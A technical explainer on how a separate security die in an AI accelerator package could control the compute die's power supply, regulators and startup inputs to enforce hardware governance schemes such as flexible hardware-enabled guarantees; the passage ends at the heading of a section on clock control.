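# How a security die inside an AI accelerator package could control the compute die

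## What is a security die, and what does a compute die depend on?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks. The accelerator a data centre buys, often called a chip, is a package of several pieces of silicon (dies) wired together so closely that they work as one device. The compute dies do the arithmetic. A security die would be a small, separately designed die in the same package that controls whether the compute dies may run.

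The security die would do that job by controlling something the compute dies cannot work without, such as their supply voltage, clock, start-up firmware or memory. A control point is any such thing that the security die can withhold or limit. Gating a compute die means using a control point to allow, limit or stop its operation.

Nobody appears to have published a prototype of a security die that gates an AI compute die, so the evidence comes from related fields: documentation of current accelerators, power-delivery engineering, server boot security, research on packages that combine dies from several makers, and policy proposals for governing AI hardware. Product documentation is good evidence of what current hardware contains, but a governance proposal is evidence only that some competent people think its idea could work.

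### Inside a current package

AMD's Instinct MI455X is a useful example because it is divided into many dies. According to AMD's 2026 white paper, the package holds eight compute dies, two "fabric and cache" dies, two input/output dies and twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes how they fit together. Four compute dies sit on top of each fabric and cache die. These larger dies contain the internal network and the memory controllers, which send reads and writes to the HBM. The input/output dies contain the links to the host processor, the network and other accelerators. A compute die in this package can therefore reach memory and the outside world only through other dies.

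HBM is memory built in stacked layers and placed right beside the logic. All of a stack's traffic passes through its base die, a logic layer at the bottom of the stack. Each of the MI455X's twelve stacks has a 2,048-bit interface, so together they need 24,576 data connections, and they deliver up to 23.3 terabytes per second.

An ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many wires in so little space, so the dies sit on an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring. For years this was a single slab of silicon large enough to hold all the dies. The MI455X uses CoWoS-L, a newer process from the manufacturer TSMC, which puts small slivers of silicon only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. An interposer can also contain transistors (engineers then call it an active interposer), and some researchers would put the security functions there. The slivers leave less room for those transistors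 than a full slab would. However, heise online's *TSMC*, a report on the company's packaging plans, describes future interposers with built-in power-management circuits, coils and capacitors.

The interposer sits on the substrate, a stiff plate that spreads the fine connections out to a spacing the circuit board below can match. In AMD's rack, four accelerators and one host processor share a tray, which takes its power from a 50-volt supply at the back. Regulators step this down to the voltage the dies use, somewhere under one volt. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator draws about 1,200 watts, according to heise online. That is 24 amperes at 50 volts, but it would be 1,500 amperes at 0.8 volts.

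NVIDIA's current design, Rubin, has much the same components as the MI455X but does not stack compute dies on other logic. NVIDIA describes two compute dies, each as large as the chip-printing equipment allows, joined by a fast link and served by up to 288 gigabytes of HBM. A security die would have two compute dies to gate in Rubin and eight in the MI455X, and the places where it could sit between compute and memory also differ. In both cases, the company that designed the compute dies is also the package integrator, which specifies how the dies go together, so another company can add a die only with the integrator's agreement.

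### From power-on to useful work

After a compute die receives power, it must complete a series of steps before it can do useful work, and each step requires something from outside the die.

1. The voltages rise. The die needs several supplies, and regulators bring them up in a set order, since a circuit whose neighbour has no power yet can draw damaging current or settle into a wrong state.
2. A reference clock arrives. This is a slow, steady timing signal. Inside the die a phase-locked loop (PLL) multiplies it up to the working frequency. The MI455X runs at up to 2,400 megahertz, so a reference of 100 megahertz, say, would need multiplying by 24. Without a reference the PLL has nothing to follow.
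3. Reset ends. While voltages and clock settle, a reset signal holds the die's circuits in a known starting state. A controller outside the die then releases it.
4. Boot code runs. A small processor on the die executes its boot ROM, a short program that nobody can alter after manufacture.
5. Firmware loads. The boot ROM fetches a larger program, usually from a memory chip on the board or from the host, and checks the maker's digital signature on it before letting it run.
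6. Memory starts up. The firmware sets the timings of the memory controllers, and only then can the die use its HBM.

Makers publish little about this sequence, but the developers of an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA's processors have documented parts of it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* describes a program that runs after reset, before the driver loads. The program configures power sequencing, clocks and PLLs, thermal management and memory timings. Most of the processor is unusable until the start-up firmware has finished. So the steps overlap in real hardware. Initial power and a basic clock start a small controller, whose firmware then brings up the power, clocks and memory for the rest of the processor.

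Hopper and Blackwell, the two NVIDIA generations before Rubin, have a dedicated NVIDIA security processor that starts running as soon as power arrives. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor has completed its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. NVIDIA's firmware would therefore already have fine control of clocks and power. An outside security die could exert only coarser control, through the power supply, the reference clock, the reset line, the source of the firmware and the path to memory.

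These candidates differ in how long the compute die needs them. It needs power, clock and memory the whole time it runs. It needs boot code and firmware only at startup, so once they have loaded, a security die that withholds them has no effect until the compute die restarts. Reset falls in between, because the compute die takes nothing from the reset line while running, but a controller can pull the line at any time.

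### Why anyone would want a separate die

Accelerators already contain security hardware. The MI455X has a root of trust, the component whose checks all later security checks rely on. According to AMD's white paper, its purpose is to keep untrusted firmware off the device. This suits a customer who trusts AMD and fears thieves or hackers. But it gives no assurance to a government that distrusts AMD or the government AMD answers to, because AMD designed it and it sits somewhere among 320 billion transistors whose layout is a trade secret.

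The most developed answer to this problem is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The idea began with researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025.

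The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), argues that states racing one another in AI will not accept limits unless they can see that their rivals keep to them. Inspections thorough enough to show this would also expose the secrets each side most wants to keep, and no neutral inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust to look at everything and report only whether the rules were kept. The paper instead proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor", an open-source processor that sits between the chip and the rest of the world and has access to the data and instructions passing each way. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model took less than some amount of computation to train, without disclosing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, for example by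 blocking the chip from operating unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), argues that the scheme's most distinctive advantages are in dealings between states.

The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. Petrie and Aarne argue for a dedicated processor because outsiders could audit it. It can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, its performance matters less, and its designers can publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. For parties who still distrust the factory, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers on the device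 and using a voting scheme, though they concede that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator.

A guarantee processor is meant to do more than a security die needs to. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell accelerator, to check that the accelerator did what its owner claims. A die that only gates the compute die has to verify a signature, keep track of time or of work done, and operate a switch. Its design is far smaller, so the argument from auditability applies to it more strongly.

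Petrie and Aarne also consider where such a component could go. They call it an "interlock" if it sits on the accelerator's data path, so that everything entering or leaving passes through it. They list four positions: a block inside the accelerator die, a chiplet (a small separate die) near it, a part of the HBM, or a relay or switch on the network. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which suits a party that does not trust the accelerator's internals. The drawback is that an interlock must handle more traffic the closer it sits to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On the H100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, about 3 terabytes per second flow to and from HBM, compared with 0.9 over the links to neighbouring accelerators and 0.128 over PCIe, the standard connection within a server. The MI455X moves nearly eight times as much data to and from its memory as the H100.

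For early use, Petrie and Aarne prefer adapting the network card to using the chiplet, because a third party might be able to adapt the card for existing accelerators. Anything built into the accelerator needs its maker's help, and they estimate that such hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when the maker starts work to displace older machines at the frontier of AI development. The estimate is rough, but it means a security die inside the package is a proposal for a later generation of accelerators.

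*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), which studies packages with dies from several vendors, raises a different objection. It argues that a security chiplet is the wrong place for a root of trust. If an untrusted factory makes the chiplet, it may be compromised. It can also monitor only the traffic that the package's internal network brings to it, so it can miss attacks by another chiplet. The paper proposes building the security functions into an active interposer instead, made in a trusted factory on an old and cheap manufacturing process.

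The point about the factory is fair, but the remedy works equally well for a small security die, which doesn't need the newest process either. The point about visibility is weaker than it seems, because a die that controls the power supply can cut the power without seeing any messages. Williams and colleagues need a guard that sees every message because they want to stop one die from tampering with another's memory.

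### Gating and observing

Much of the literature on AI hardware governance concerns devices that monitor accelerators, which can be mistaken for devices that control them. The contents page of the flexHEG technical report lists a "guarantee chiplet" among its broad options, next to another for modifying the HBM. *Guaranteeable Memory*, a workshop abstract by Petrie, combines the two in an open-source chiplet beneath the HBM stacks. The chiplet would read the memory traffic directly and support signed statements about what the accelerator had run, using snapshots of memory, records of instructions, or spot checks that repeat a random sample of the computation. These methods only observe the computation, so if the chiplet detected a forbidden training run, the run would continue until someone outside intervened.

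The transaction monitors that Williams and colleagues describe can block individual reads and writes. Each monitor sits between a die and the network in the interposer and checks every request against a table of permitted addresses. If the table does not allow a request, the monitor drops it and returns an error. A companion circuit, which checks the messages that keep different processors' copies of memory consistent, slowed a 64-core test system by about 4 percent on average. Neither circuit was meant to decide whether a die may run at all, but both show that hardware between a die and its memory can block traffic as well as record it.

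The choice between verification and enforcement affects how much physical protection the device needs. Petrie and Aarne note that for verification, tampering only has to leave visible traces, because an owner who wants to pass inspection must avoid leaving any. Traces do not deter an owner who has decided to break the rules openly, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before that owner can bypass the controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates reporting from enforcement. Its main example of enforcement is a chip that operates only while it holds a licence, a signed permission limited in time or in amount of work.

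### Commodity inputs and secret inputs

If a security die withholds the reference clock, anyone who can connect a suitable oscillator to the right contact can supply a substitute, because the signal is a plain, regular wave. The compute die cannot detect the substitution. The clock is therefore a commodity input, as are the supply voltages and the reset level.

A secret input is a key or a signed reply that only the genuine security die can provide. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which the accelerator's firmware is encrypted and the key comes from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a number from tiny irregularities in its own material. Here the material is a conducting mesh in the wall of the enclosure, so cutting the mesh changes the number and the firmware stays unreadable. They also point out that an attacker needs the decrypted firmware only once to start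 every accelerator of that model, and that a single employee of the maker could leak it. A better secret input would be different every time. The compute die would send a random number and run only if it received the correct signature for that number.

That arrangement requires the compute die's designer to include a circuit that sends the number, checks the reply and prevents the die from running without it. Controlling commodity inputs requires much less work from the designer, but its security depends entirely on how hard it is to reach the wires. This is the main reason to put the security die inside the package and not on the board. A technician with a soldering iron can reach the clock line on a board, but an attacker trying to reach it inside a package has to open the assembly and make contact with connections a fraction of a millimetre apart without ruining the dies.

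A secret input also depends on commodity ones. The circuit that checks a signature runs on an ordinary supply voltage, and Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack that briefly disturbs this voltage at the moment of the check so that a false signature passes. Designers defend against it by repeating the check several times.

### Five tests for a control point

The control points differ enough that a single ranking would hide most of what matters. Five questions bring out the differences.

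Control points differ in how much of the compute die's work they cover. An owner can divide an MI455X into as many as eight partitions, each with one compute die and 54 gigabytes of memory. A control point that reached only seven of the eight dies would still leave a small working accelerator. A control point may also cover only some kinds of work. A gate on the network, for example, doesn't affect a job that fits inside one package.

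How quickly the security die's decision must take effect depends on the purpose. A rule that firmware must be no more than three months old works just as well if the compute die takes a minute to stop, but a minute is too slow against someone drilling into the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne warn that regenerating a key from the enclosure might take seconds, which would be too slow for some attacks, whereas the response time of active sensors is closer to milliseconds.

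Some control points can only stop the compute die, while others can also limit it. The difference matters more for AI than for most computing, because a large training run ties thousands of accelerators together and losing one can interrupt them all. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days even without security dies. A control that could slow an accelerator would give its owner time to correct a mistake or renew a permission before the whole run halted.

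Whether another source could replace what the security die withholds depends partly on whether the input is a commodity or a secret, and partly on the effort required per device. Stealing a model's weights may require breaking into only one accelerator. Petrie and Aarne observe that escaping a licensing scheme may mean modifying thousands or millions. A bypass that takes a skilled technician a day per package could therefore defeat the protection of the weights but leave the licensing scheme largely intact.

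The last test is overhead, which includes money, silicon area, power, delay, lost reliability and years of design work. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would accept an overhead of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level political backing. The choice of control point can determine which of these limits a design meets. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over PCIe would take about 0.5 percent of its computing power, and encrypting everything that passes between it and its HBM would take about 11 percent.

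## Can the security die control the compute die's power?

A security die that controls the compute die's power supply can stop that die regardless of what software it is running. But a large compute die draws thousands of amperes at less than a volt, far more current than a few square millimetres of silicon can carry. Earlier in the supply path, the voltage is higher, so the same power requires much less current. What a security die can do therefore depends on where along that path it acts.

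### From the rack to the transistors

The compute die's power starts as alternating current at 400 to 480 volts, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), a survey by Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi of how AI processors get their power. A power supply in the rack converts it to direct current at 48 to 54 volts. Regulators on the server board then lower it to 12 volts, and then to the voltage of the die. NVIDIA's newer scheme, introduced in 2025, brings direct current into the rack at 800 volts, but the last conversion must still bring the voltage below one volt.

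That final voltage has fallen from about 1 volt to between 0.6 and 0.8 volts while power has risen, and both changes raise the current. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Voltage Regulation Moves Into The Package*, Mukund Krishna of the regulator maker Empower Semiconductor puts today's currents at 1,000 to 1,500 amperes. Zahner and colleagues cite projections of 2,000 amperes or more by 2028.

A conductor with resistance R carrying a current I loses I²R watts as heat, so doubling the current quadruples the loss. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, Intel Foundry, August 2026) compares two accelerators with regulators on the board. The 1,000-watt accelerator needs 1,252 watts at the regulators' input, because the regulators lose 163 watts and the wiring loses 89. The 5,000-watt accelerator needs 8,301 watts, and its wiring alone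 loses 2,222, almost exactly 25 times as much as the smaller one's. Five times the current through the same resistance would produce that increase, so the larger case looks like a calculation that assumes unimproved wiring rather than a measurement.

Engineers respond by moving the last voltage conversion closer to the transistors. Some designs put the regulators on the back of the board, directly under the processor. An integrated voltage regulator (IVR) is small enough to sit even closer, in the package itself. It can go on the package's underside, beside the dies, within the layers of the substrate or in the bottom die of a stack. Power can then enter the package at a higher voltage and lower current, which also frees some of the package's scarce contacts for signals. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)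 lists designs that feed the last stage at 1.8 to 12 volts.

*Implementing Vertical Power Delivery for AI Processors*, a talk by Roth, Ranucci and Chen from TSMC and Princeton University, estimates how much power regulators in or under the package would save for a 5,000-watt load. It puts the total loss at 3,400 watts without them, 2,860 watts with regulators under the package and 1,960 watts with regulators inside it. The talk presents these figures as hypothetical. They are based on an assumed regulator that halves the voltage at 85 percent efficiency and on estimated resistances from several sources.

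Most of the saving comes from halving the current through the board and the solder balls beneath the package, which cuts the loss there from 3,000 watts to 750. The in-package regulator loses 810 watts, but that figure looks a little low because it is 15 percent of the regulator's output, and a regulator with 85 percent efficiency loses 15 percent of its input. Correcting this raises the regulator's loss to about 950 watts and the total to about 2,100, still far below 3,400.

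The package integrator therefore has a commercial reason to move power conversion into the package even without a security die. A security die could then control power through regulators that would already be there.

### Which in-package regulators exist

Intel has sold processors with integrated regulators since about 2012. In the early versions, the switching circuits were on the processor die and the coils were in the package. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that Xeon server processors since the fourth generation have used smaller magnetic coils. Apple ships a regulator with coils built onto its die, the APL1028, which TechInsights took apart.

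Intel's arrangement would suit a security die poorly because the last voltage conversion happens on the compute die, and an outside die could control only the input to that conversion. Accelerators are likely to differ. Zahner and colleagues note that a graphics processor needs a few large supply regions, while a general-purpose processor needs several per core, and that designers of graphics processors do not build the regulator into the main die. The regulator could therefore be a separate chiplet.

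Such chiplets are at an earlier stage. Intel's version, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the C2VR, uses capacitors instead of coils and accepts up to 2.4 volts. They report an efficiency above 90 percent and an output of 10 amperes per square millimetre, citing a 2024 journal paper on a single-die converter. The evidence is therefore for a circuit, not a product that delivers thousands of amperes. Another capacitor-based design in the survey reached 5.7 amperes per square millimetre at a peak efficiency of 90.6 percent, but the whole device delivered at most 7 amperes, so supplying 2,000 amperes would take 286 of them.

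Ferric's coil-based Fe1766 regulator delivers 160 amperes at 4.5 amperes per square millimetre, according to How2Power's *IVR Delivers 4.5 A/mm2 In Chip-Scale Module* (2026). Ferric gives its efficiency as 89 percent at full output and was sending samples to AI processor developers in May 2026. Noah Sturcken, Ferric's chief executive, put competing modules from Infineon at 2 amperes per square millimetre. In a SEMICON Taiwan conference talk, *Next Step-Function Change in AI Data Center Power Delivery*, the start-up PowerLattice presented its PL1816 regulator chiplet as a working part. Intel researchers have built regulators into a stacked package with an active interposer, according to eeNews Europe's *Fully integrated voltage regulator for 3D chiplet packages*.

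Marvell, which designs custom accelerators for other companies, offers voltage regulators integrated into the accelerator package. Its partners include Infineon, Empower, Ferric and Endura, according to GuruFocus. This is a useful precedent for a security die because Marvell accepts parts from outside suppliers on the path that matters most to performance. However, it uses those parts because they save power, which a security die would not do.

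### The current at each point

A compute die that uses 1,400 watts at 0.7 volts draws 2,000 amperes, the level that the survey projects for 2028. If the last regulator is 90 percent efficient, it takes in 1,556 watts and turns 156 of them into heat. The table shows the current at four points along the supply path, and the power a security die would lose at each point in a 0.1 milliohm switch. That resistance was chosen only for comparison.

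| Where the security die acts | Voltage | Current | Voltage lost in the switch | Heat in the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last regulator | 0.7 V | 2,000 A | 200 mV | 400 W |
| Before a regulator like Intel's C2VR | 2.4 V | about 650 A | 65 mV | 42 W |
| Before a 12-volt regulator | 12 V | about 130 A | 13 mV | 1.7 W |
| Before a 48-volt regulator | 48 V | about 32 A | 3 mV | 0.1 W |

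At 0.7 volts, the 0.1-milliohm switch would drop more than a quarter of the voltage. A tolerable switch would need a resistance closer to the 5 to 7 microhms that Zahner and colleagues give for the best vertical supply paths. A switch with that resistance would be large and would still add 20 to 28 watts of heat. At 12 volts, the 0.1-milliohm switch would have little effect.

### A security die that carries the full current

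A simple switch after the regulator therefore makes little sense. If the security die has to carry all 2,000 amperes, it should also act as the regulator. The regulator would need 200 square millimetres at 10 amperes per square millimetre, 444 square millimetres at Ferric's density, and 1,000 square millimetres at 2 amperes per square millimetre. The last of these is larger than chip-printing equipment can make as one die.

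Even 200 square millimetres is hard to call small. *Chiplet-Based RISC-V SoC with Modular AI Acceleration* (2025) proposes a modest AI package with a separate security controller measuring 3 by 2 millimetres. A regulating security die at Intel's density would be more than 30 times as large. Most of that area would hold power switches and capacitors in a repeating pattern, which auditors could check more easily than the same area of logic. But the die would need a manufacturing process suited to dense capacitors or magnetic coils, which would narrow the choice of factory.

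The 156 watts of heat would also be released next to or underneath a die that is already hard to cool, and the security die would have to keep its keys and logic working there. *A Comprehensive Design Framework for Vertical Power Delivery in High-Performance Computing* (Krishnakumar, Popryho and colleagues, 2026) cites temperatures above 100 °C in the power switches of this kind of regulator.

The integrator could instead divide the work among many regulator chiplets and build a small permission check into each. Thirteen modules of the Fe1766's size would supply the example die. Krishnakumar and colleagues favour dividing the work much further, into tens or hundreds of regulator cells under the load, partly because the other cells can take over when one fails. That redundancy also means a security designer cannot stop the compute die by shutting off only a few cells. If an attacker kept just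 two of the thirteen modules on, those two could supply 320 amperes, enough for the die to run slowly.

### A security die that switches the input

Switching the power before it reaches the regulators is easier. At 12 volts, the security die, or a power transistor it directly controls, would handle about 130 amperes. One switch could cut off every regulator downstream, and the regulators could come from any supplier.

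Putting the switch in the package works best if the regulators are there too. If they stay on the board, as in most current machines, the 12-volt supply would have to enter the package, pass through the switch and come back out to the regulators. Anyone could then bypass the switch by connecting the supply directly to the regulators on the board. In that case it is better to put the switch on the board too, although the package would no longer protect it.

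The current that the switch must carry also depends on the input voltage. Intel's chiplet accepts no more than 2.4 volts, so a switch in front of it would carry about 650 amperes. Bringing 48 volts into the package would reduce the current to 32 amperes, but the regulators for it are further from production. Krishnakumar and colleagues model a system that converts 48 volts to 1 volt directly under the load, with an overall efficiency of 84 percent and regulators filling 54 percent of the area beneath the load. They have not built it, and they describe stacking several substrate layers with working components inside them as an open manufacturing problem. A 12-volt input is more plausible for the next few years.

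The wiring also restricts where the security die can sit. Sturcken told Semiconductor Engineering that a silicon interposer usually has too much resistance to carry power sideways, so customers who place regulators on the interposer route the power down into the substrate first. Power passing through a security die on the interposer would have to take the same route. The security die could instead sit on the substrate near the power contacts, or stay on the interposer and control a separate power transistor through a short wire.

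An input switch can only turn the power on or off. It also has to close gradually, because the uncharged capacitors behind it would otherwise draw a damaging surge of current.

### A security die that only gives commands

In the least demanding design, regulators made by other companies supply the current, and the security die controls them. A regulator usually has an enable line, a wire whose voltage turns the regulator on or off. Many regulators also accept commands over a serial connection. Ferric's module has two serial interfaces, a 1-megahertz one that follows the PMBus standard and a 50-megahertz one that follows AVSBus. They can be used to control the output voltage and read the current, voltage and temperature.

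The 3-by-2-millimetre controller in *Chiplet-Based RISC-V SoC* would be about the right size for a security die that controls the compute die's power. The proposal also includes an input/output and power-management chiplet that shifts power between dies according to workload. Connecting the controller to that chiplet would give the security die this control. Google's Titan chip is already involved in power sequencing on server boards.

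A compute die changes its own voltage as its workload changes, so a security die that took over the serial connection would have to relay the compute die's requests and block any outside the permitted range. The range needs a fixed upper limit, since too high a voltage, whether accidental or deliberate, can destroy the compute die.

Limiting the number of active phases would crash the accelerator instead of slowing it, unless the compute die had reduced its demand first. A phase is one of several parallel branches that share a regulator's output. The Fe1766 has 16, each carrying 10 amperes at full load, and it turns phases off automatically when demand is low. If a security die allowed only four, the module could supply 40 amperes. The compute die would receive no notice of the limit, and when it tried to draw more, the voltage would sag or the module's over-current protection would shut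 it down.

The weak point is the command that the security die sends to the regulators, because an enable line carries a plain voltage level that an attacker could imitate with almost no current. The integrator could prevent this by choosing regulators that accept only signed commands, but each regulator would then need a key and a circuit to check signatures, and auditors would have to examine the regulators as well as the security die.

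### How quickly the compute die stops

When the supply stops, the compute die runs for a moment on the charge stored in nearby capacitors. The time is

t = C × ΔV / I

where C is the capacitance, ΔV is how far the voltage can fall before the logic fails, and I is the current. Zahner and colleagues give 20 to 200 nanofarads per square millimetre for the metal-layer capacitors that designers build into dies. An 800-square-millimetre die covered with them would have 16 to 160 microfarads. If the logic fails after a drop of 0.2 volts, a die drawing 2,000 amperes stops in 1.6 to 16 nanoseconds. With the densest capacitors in the survey, which manufacturers etch into deep trenches, the time rises to 120 nanoseconds.

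The 800 square millimetres and the 0.2 volts are assumptions, and the formula treats the current as constant, although it falls with the voltage. None of this changes the order of magnitude much. A nearly idle die drawing 20 amperes would last a hundred times as long, which is still at most 12 microseconds.

Cutting the power further upstream leaves more stored charge for the compute die to run on. If the regulators were on the board with 10 millifarads of capacitors after them, the compute die could run for about a microsecond longer. If the security die switched a 12-volt input with 1 millifarad behind it, and the regulators kept working until that input fell to 6 volts, the compute die would have about 35 microseconds. The delay is longer still at the server's power supply. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) reports measurements on a 1-kilowatt supply feeding one graphics processor. When the processor's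 current on the 12-volt line jumped from about 5 to nearly 20 amperes, the current drawn from the mains took tens of milliseconds to catch up. Energy stored in the supply covered the difference, and it would also power the processor briefly after the supply was unplugged.

Sending the command may take longer than the discharge. A 32-bit message takes 32 microseconds to send at 1 megahertz and 0.64 microseconds at 50 megahertz, and only then can the regulator act. A direct enable wire avoids this transmission delay. All these times are shorter than the milliseconds Petrie and Aarne expect tamper sensors to take, so a power gate would rarely be the slowest part of the response.

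Cutting the compute die's power stops the arithmetic but does not necessarily erase data. Once the logic fails, the current falls, so the remaining charge drains more slowly. The HBM has its own power supplies and may keep its contents. To protect model weights from someone opening the package, the security die has to deal with the memory separately.

### Slowing the die by lowering its voltage

Power can also serve as a limit. A processor uses energy mainly to charge and discharge the tiny capacitances in its circuits, as seminar slides from the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society (2022) explain. The dynamic power, the part that this switching consumes, is roughly

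P ≈ C × V² × f

where C is now the capacitance that switches in each cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. A small change in voltage has a large effect. Ferric's own example is a reduction from 800 to 720 millivolts, which cuts dynamic power by about 19 percent. Ferric offers this as a way to save energy at the same speed, since a faster regulator needs less margin against dips in voltage.

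A security die would instead lower the voltage below what full speed requires. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so if the clock stayed the same, some results would arrive too late and the compute die would make errors or crash. The clock therefore has to slow down before the voltage drops. If both fell by a seventh, with the voltage going from 0.7 to 0.6 volts, speed would drop by 14 percent and, by the formula, dynamic power would drop by about 37 percent.

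The order matters because regulators can be fast. Endura Technologies sells one that changes its output by more than 1 volt per 200 nanoseconds, according to How2Power, so a cut of 0.1 volts could take under 20 nanoseconds. A security die that cut the voltage that quickly without warning would probably crash the compute die instead of slowing it. The security die needs either firmware on the compute die that responds to a warning, or control of the clock as well.

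Even so, a voltage limit would constrain an owner who replaced the compute die's firmware to remove a frequency limit, because the logic cannot run much faster than the supply voltage allows. The limit is approximate. Designers leave safety margins that an owner could use up, and at the same voltage, colder dies run faster and manufacturing variation makes some dies faster than others.

Lowering the voltage also has a limited effect, because below some minimum voltage the logic stops working at any speed. It might cut the compute die's speed by a few tens of percent, but not by 90%. Work that mostly waits on memory would slow down even less. Switching the power off for part of each minute could reduce the average speed further, but each interruption would erase the data on the die and require a new start-up.

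The regulators' voltage and current readings may be more useful for a licensing scheme. If the readings are trustworthy, the security die can use them to calculate how much energy the compute die has used. Energy is only a rough measure of computation, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and on how well the software uses the hardware. But a licence for a fixed number of kilowatt-hours would not need any report from the compute die.

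### Separate supplies and an orderly shutdown

A package has more than one power supply. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that compute, memory and input/output dies need different voltages and currents and react differently to sudden changes. The security die's designer can choose which supplies it controls. Cutting only the compute logic's supply stops the arithmetic but leaves the HBM and the links to other accelerators powered. In a package like the MI455X, whose memory controllers are on other dies, the contents of memory could survive. If the controllers are on the compute die, its firmware would first have to put the HBM into a mode where it refreshes itself to preserve the contents.

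Some of the compute die's power supplies carry very little current. A PLL often has its own supply, because noise on the main one would disturb its timing, and the compute die can't run at speed without its PLLs. A small security die could easily carry all the current for a PLL supply. But because the current is so small, an attacker who reached the right contact could provide it from an ordinary laboratory power supply.

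If one supply is switched off while its neighbours stay on, a powered die can push current through its signal wires into an unpowered one. Starting the supplies in the wrong order carries the same risk. The security die therefore has to shut the supplies down in a set order, usually the reverse of the start-up order, and isolate the signals between the dies.

Suddenly cutting power to a load as large as the compute die also makes the supply voltage overshoot, which affects other dies on the same supply. According to the survey, an accelerator's current can change by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more when the chip goes from idle to full load, while the voltage must stay within 5 to 10 percent of its target.

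The security die can avoid most of these problems by sending a warning before it cuts the power. It would signal the compute die to stop, allow a set time for saving work, and then cut the power whether or not the compute die has stopped. Copying all 288 gigabytes of a Rubin accelerator's memory to storage at 100 gigabytes per second would take about three seconds. That is much longer than the electrical cut-off takes, but acceptable when a licence has expired. After a detected break-in, the security die would cut the power without warning.

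### The security die's own supply

The security die has to run before the compute die, so it cannot depend on any supply that it turns on itself. It needs a small always-on supply, which the board could provide from its standby power. A second contact and a simple linear regulator on the security die would be enough, because a chip of this kind needs perhaps a watt.

An owner controls the board, so they can switch the security die off. When they do, the power gate must stay open so that no current flows. This requires an input switch that conducts only while something drives it, and an enable line that defaults to "off". With the opposite default, an owner could run the compute die without restriction by cutting the security die's small power supply.

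Brief voltage disturbances can defeat a signature check, and they are harder to prevent than a complete loss of power because the security die shares a package with the compute die, whose current swings by thousands of amperes. Krishnakumar and colleagues warn that a fault in a regulator can spread through a shared supply network in less than a microsecond. These risks are reasons to give the security die separate power wiring, its own capacitors, and a detector that resets it when the voltage leaves a narrow range.

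To enforce a licence that expires on a date, the security die must also account for time that passes while the machine is unplugged, which requires a battery or a trusted source of time outside the package. Counting energy or operating hours instead avoids this, because the die only has to keep the count in non-volatile memory.

### Could someone replace the regulator?

Because power is a commodity input, a power gate protects only as well as the wires behind it.

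Regulators on the board are physically accessible. Amkor, a packaging company, told Semiconductor Engineering that NVIDIA's boards carry dozens of power chips around the processor. Repair technicians replace parts like these, and the command wires between them are also exposed. If a security die in the package controlled regulators on the board, a competent workshop could probably bypass it without opening the package.

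With the regulators inside the package, the connections are buried under or between the dies, and any substitute supply has to meet very strict electrical limits. Zahner and colleagues give the standard formula for the highest resistance (strictly, impedance) that a supply network may have, which is the permitted voltage dip divided by the largest step in current. For a dip of 5 percent, or 35 millivolts, and a step of 2,000 amperes, the limit is 17.5 microhms. One metre of copper bar with a cross-section of one square centimetre has about ten times that resistance. An outside supply on cables therefore could not run the die at full load, even if someone managed to attach it.

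An attacker may not need the compute die to run at full speed. At a lower clock frequency, the die draws less current and tolerates a worse power supply, so a substitute supply that couldn't support full speed might still support slow operation. Slow operation would be acceptable to someone who wants to read out one set of model weights, but not to a company that wants to train on thousands of accelerators.

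The three designs also differ in what an attacker must provide to bypass the security die. If the die is the regulator, the attacker must supply 2,000 amperes at 0.7 volts. If it switches a 12-volt input, about 130 amperes at the right point are enough, because the package's own regulators convert the input to the lower voltage. If it only gives commands, the attacker needs to imitate a signal. All three points can lie inside the package, and reaching any of them risks destroying the dies, but each design is electrically much easier to bypass than the one before. The input switch seems the best compromise on current evidence, because it is small enough to audit and passes a current that an intruder would struggle to deliver through a microscopic contact.

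Testing could undo some of this protection. Krishnakumar and colleagues note that engineers cannot reach the individual stages of a single embedded regulator after assembly, which makes faults hard to find. They consider this a drawback, but it helps security. Their own design would let engineers turn on selected regulator cells for testing after assembly. If a test command worked without the security die's permission, an attacker could use it more easily than drilling into the package.

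None of these obstacles affects the package integrator, which could leave out the security die and connect the power supply directly to the compute die. The compute die would then run normally. Only inspecting finished packages would reveal the omission, and only a compute die that also requires a secret input would prevent it.

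## Can it stop or slow the compute die's clock?

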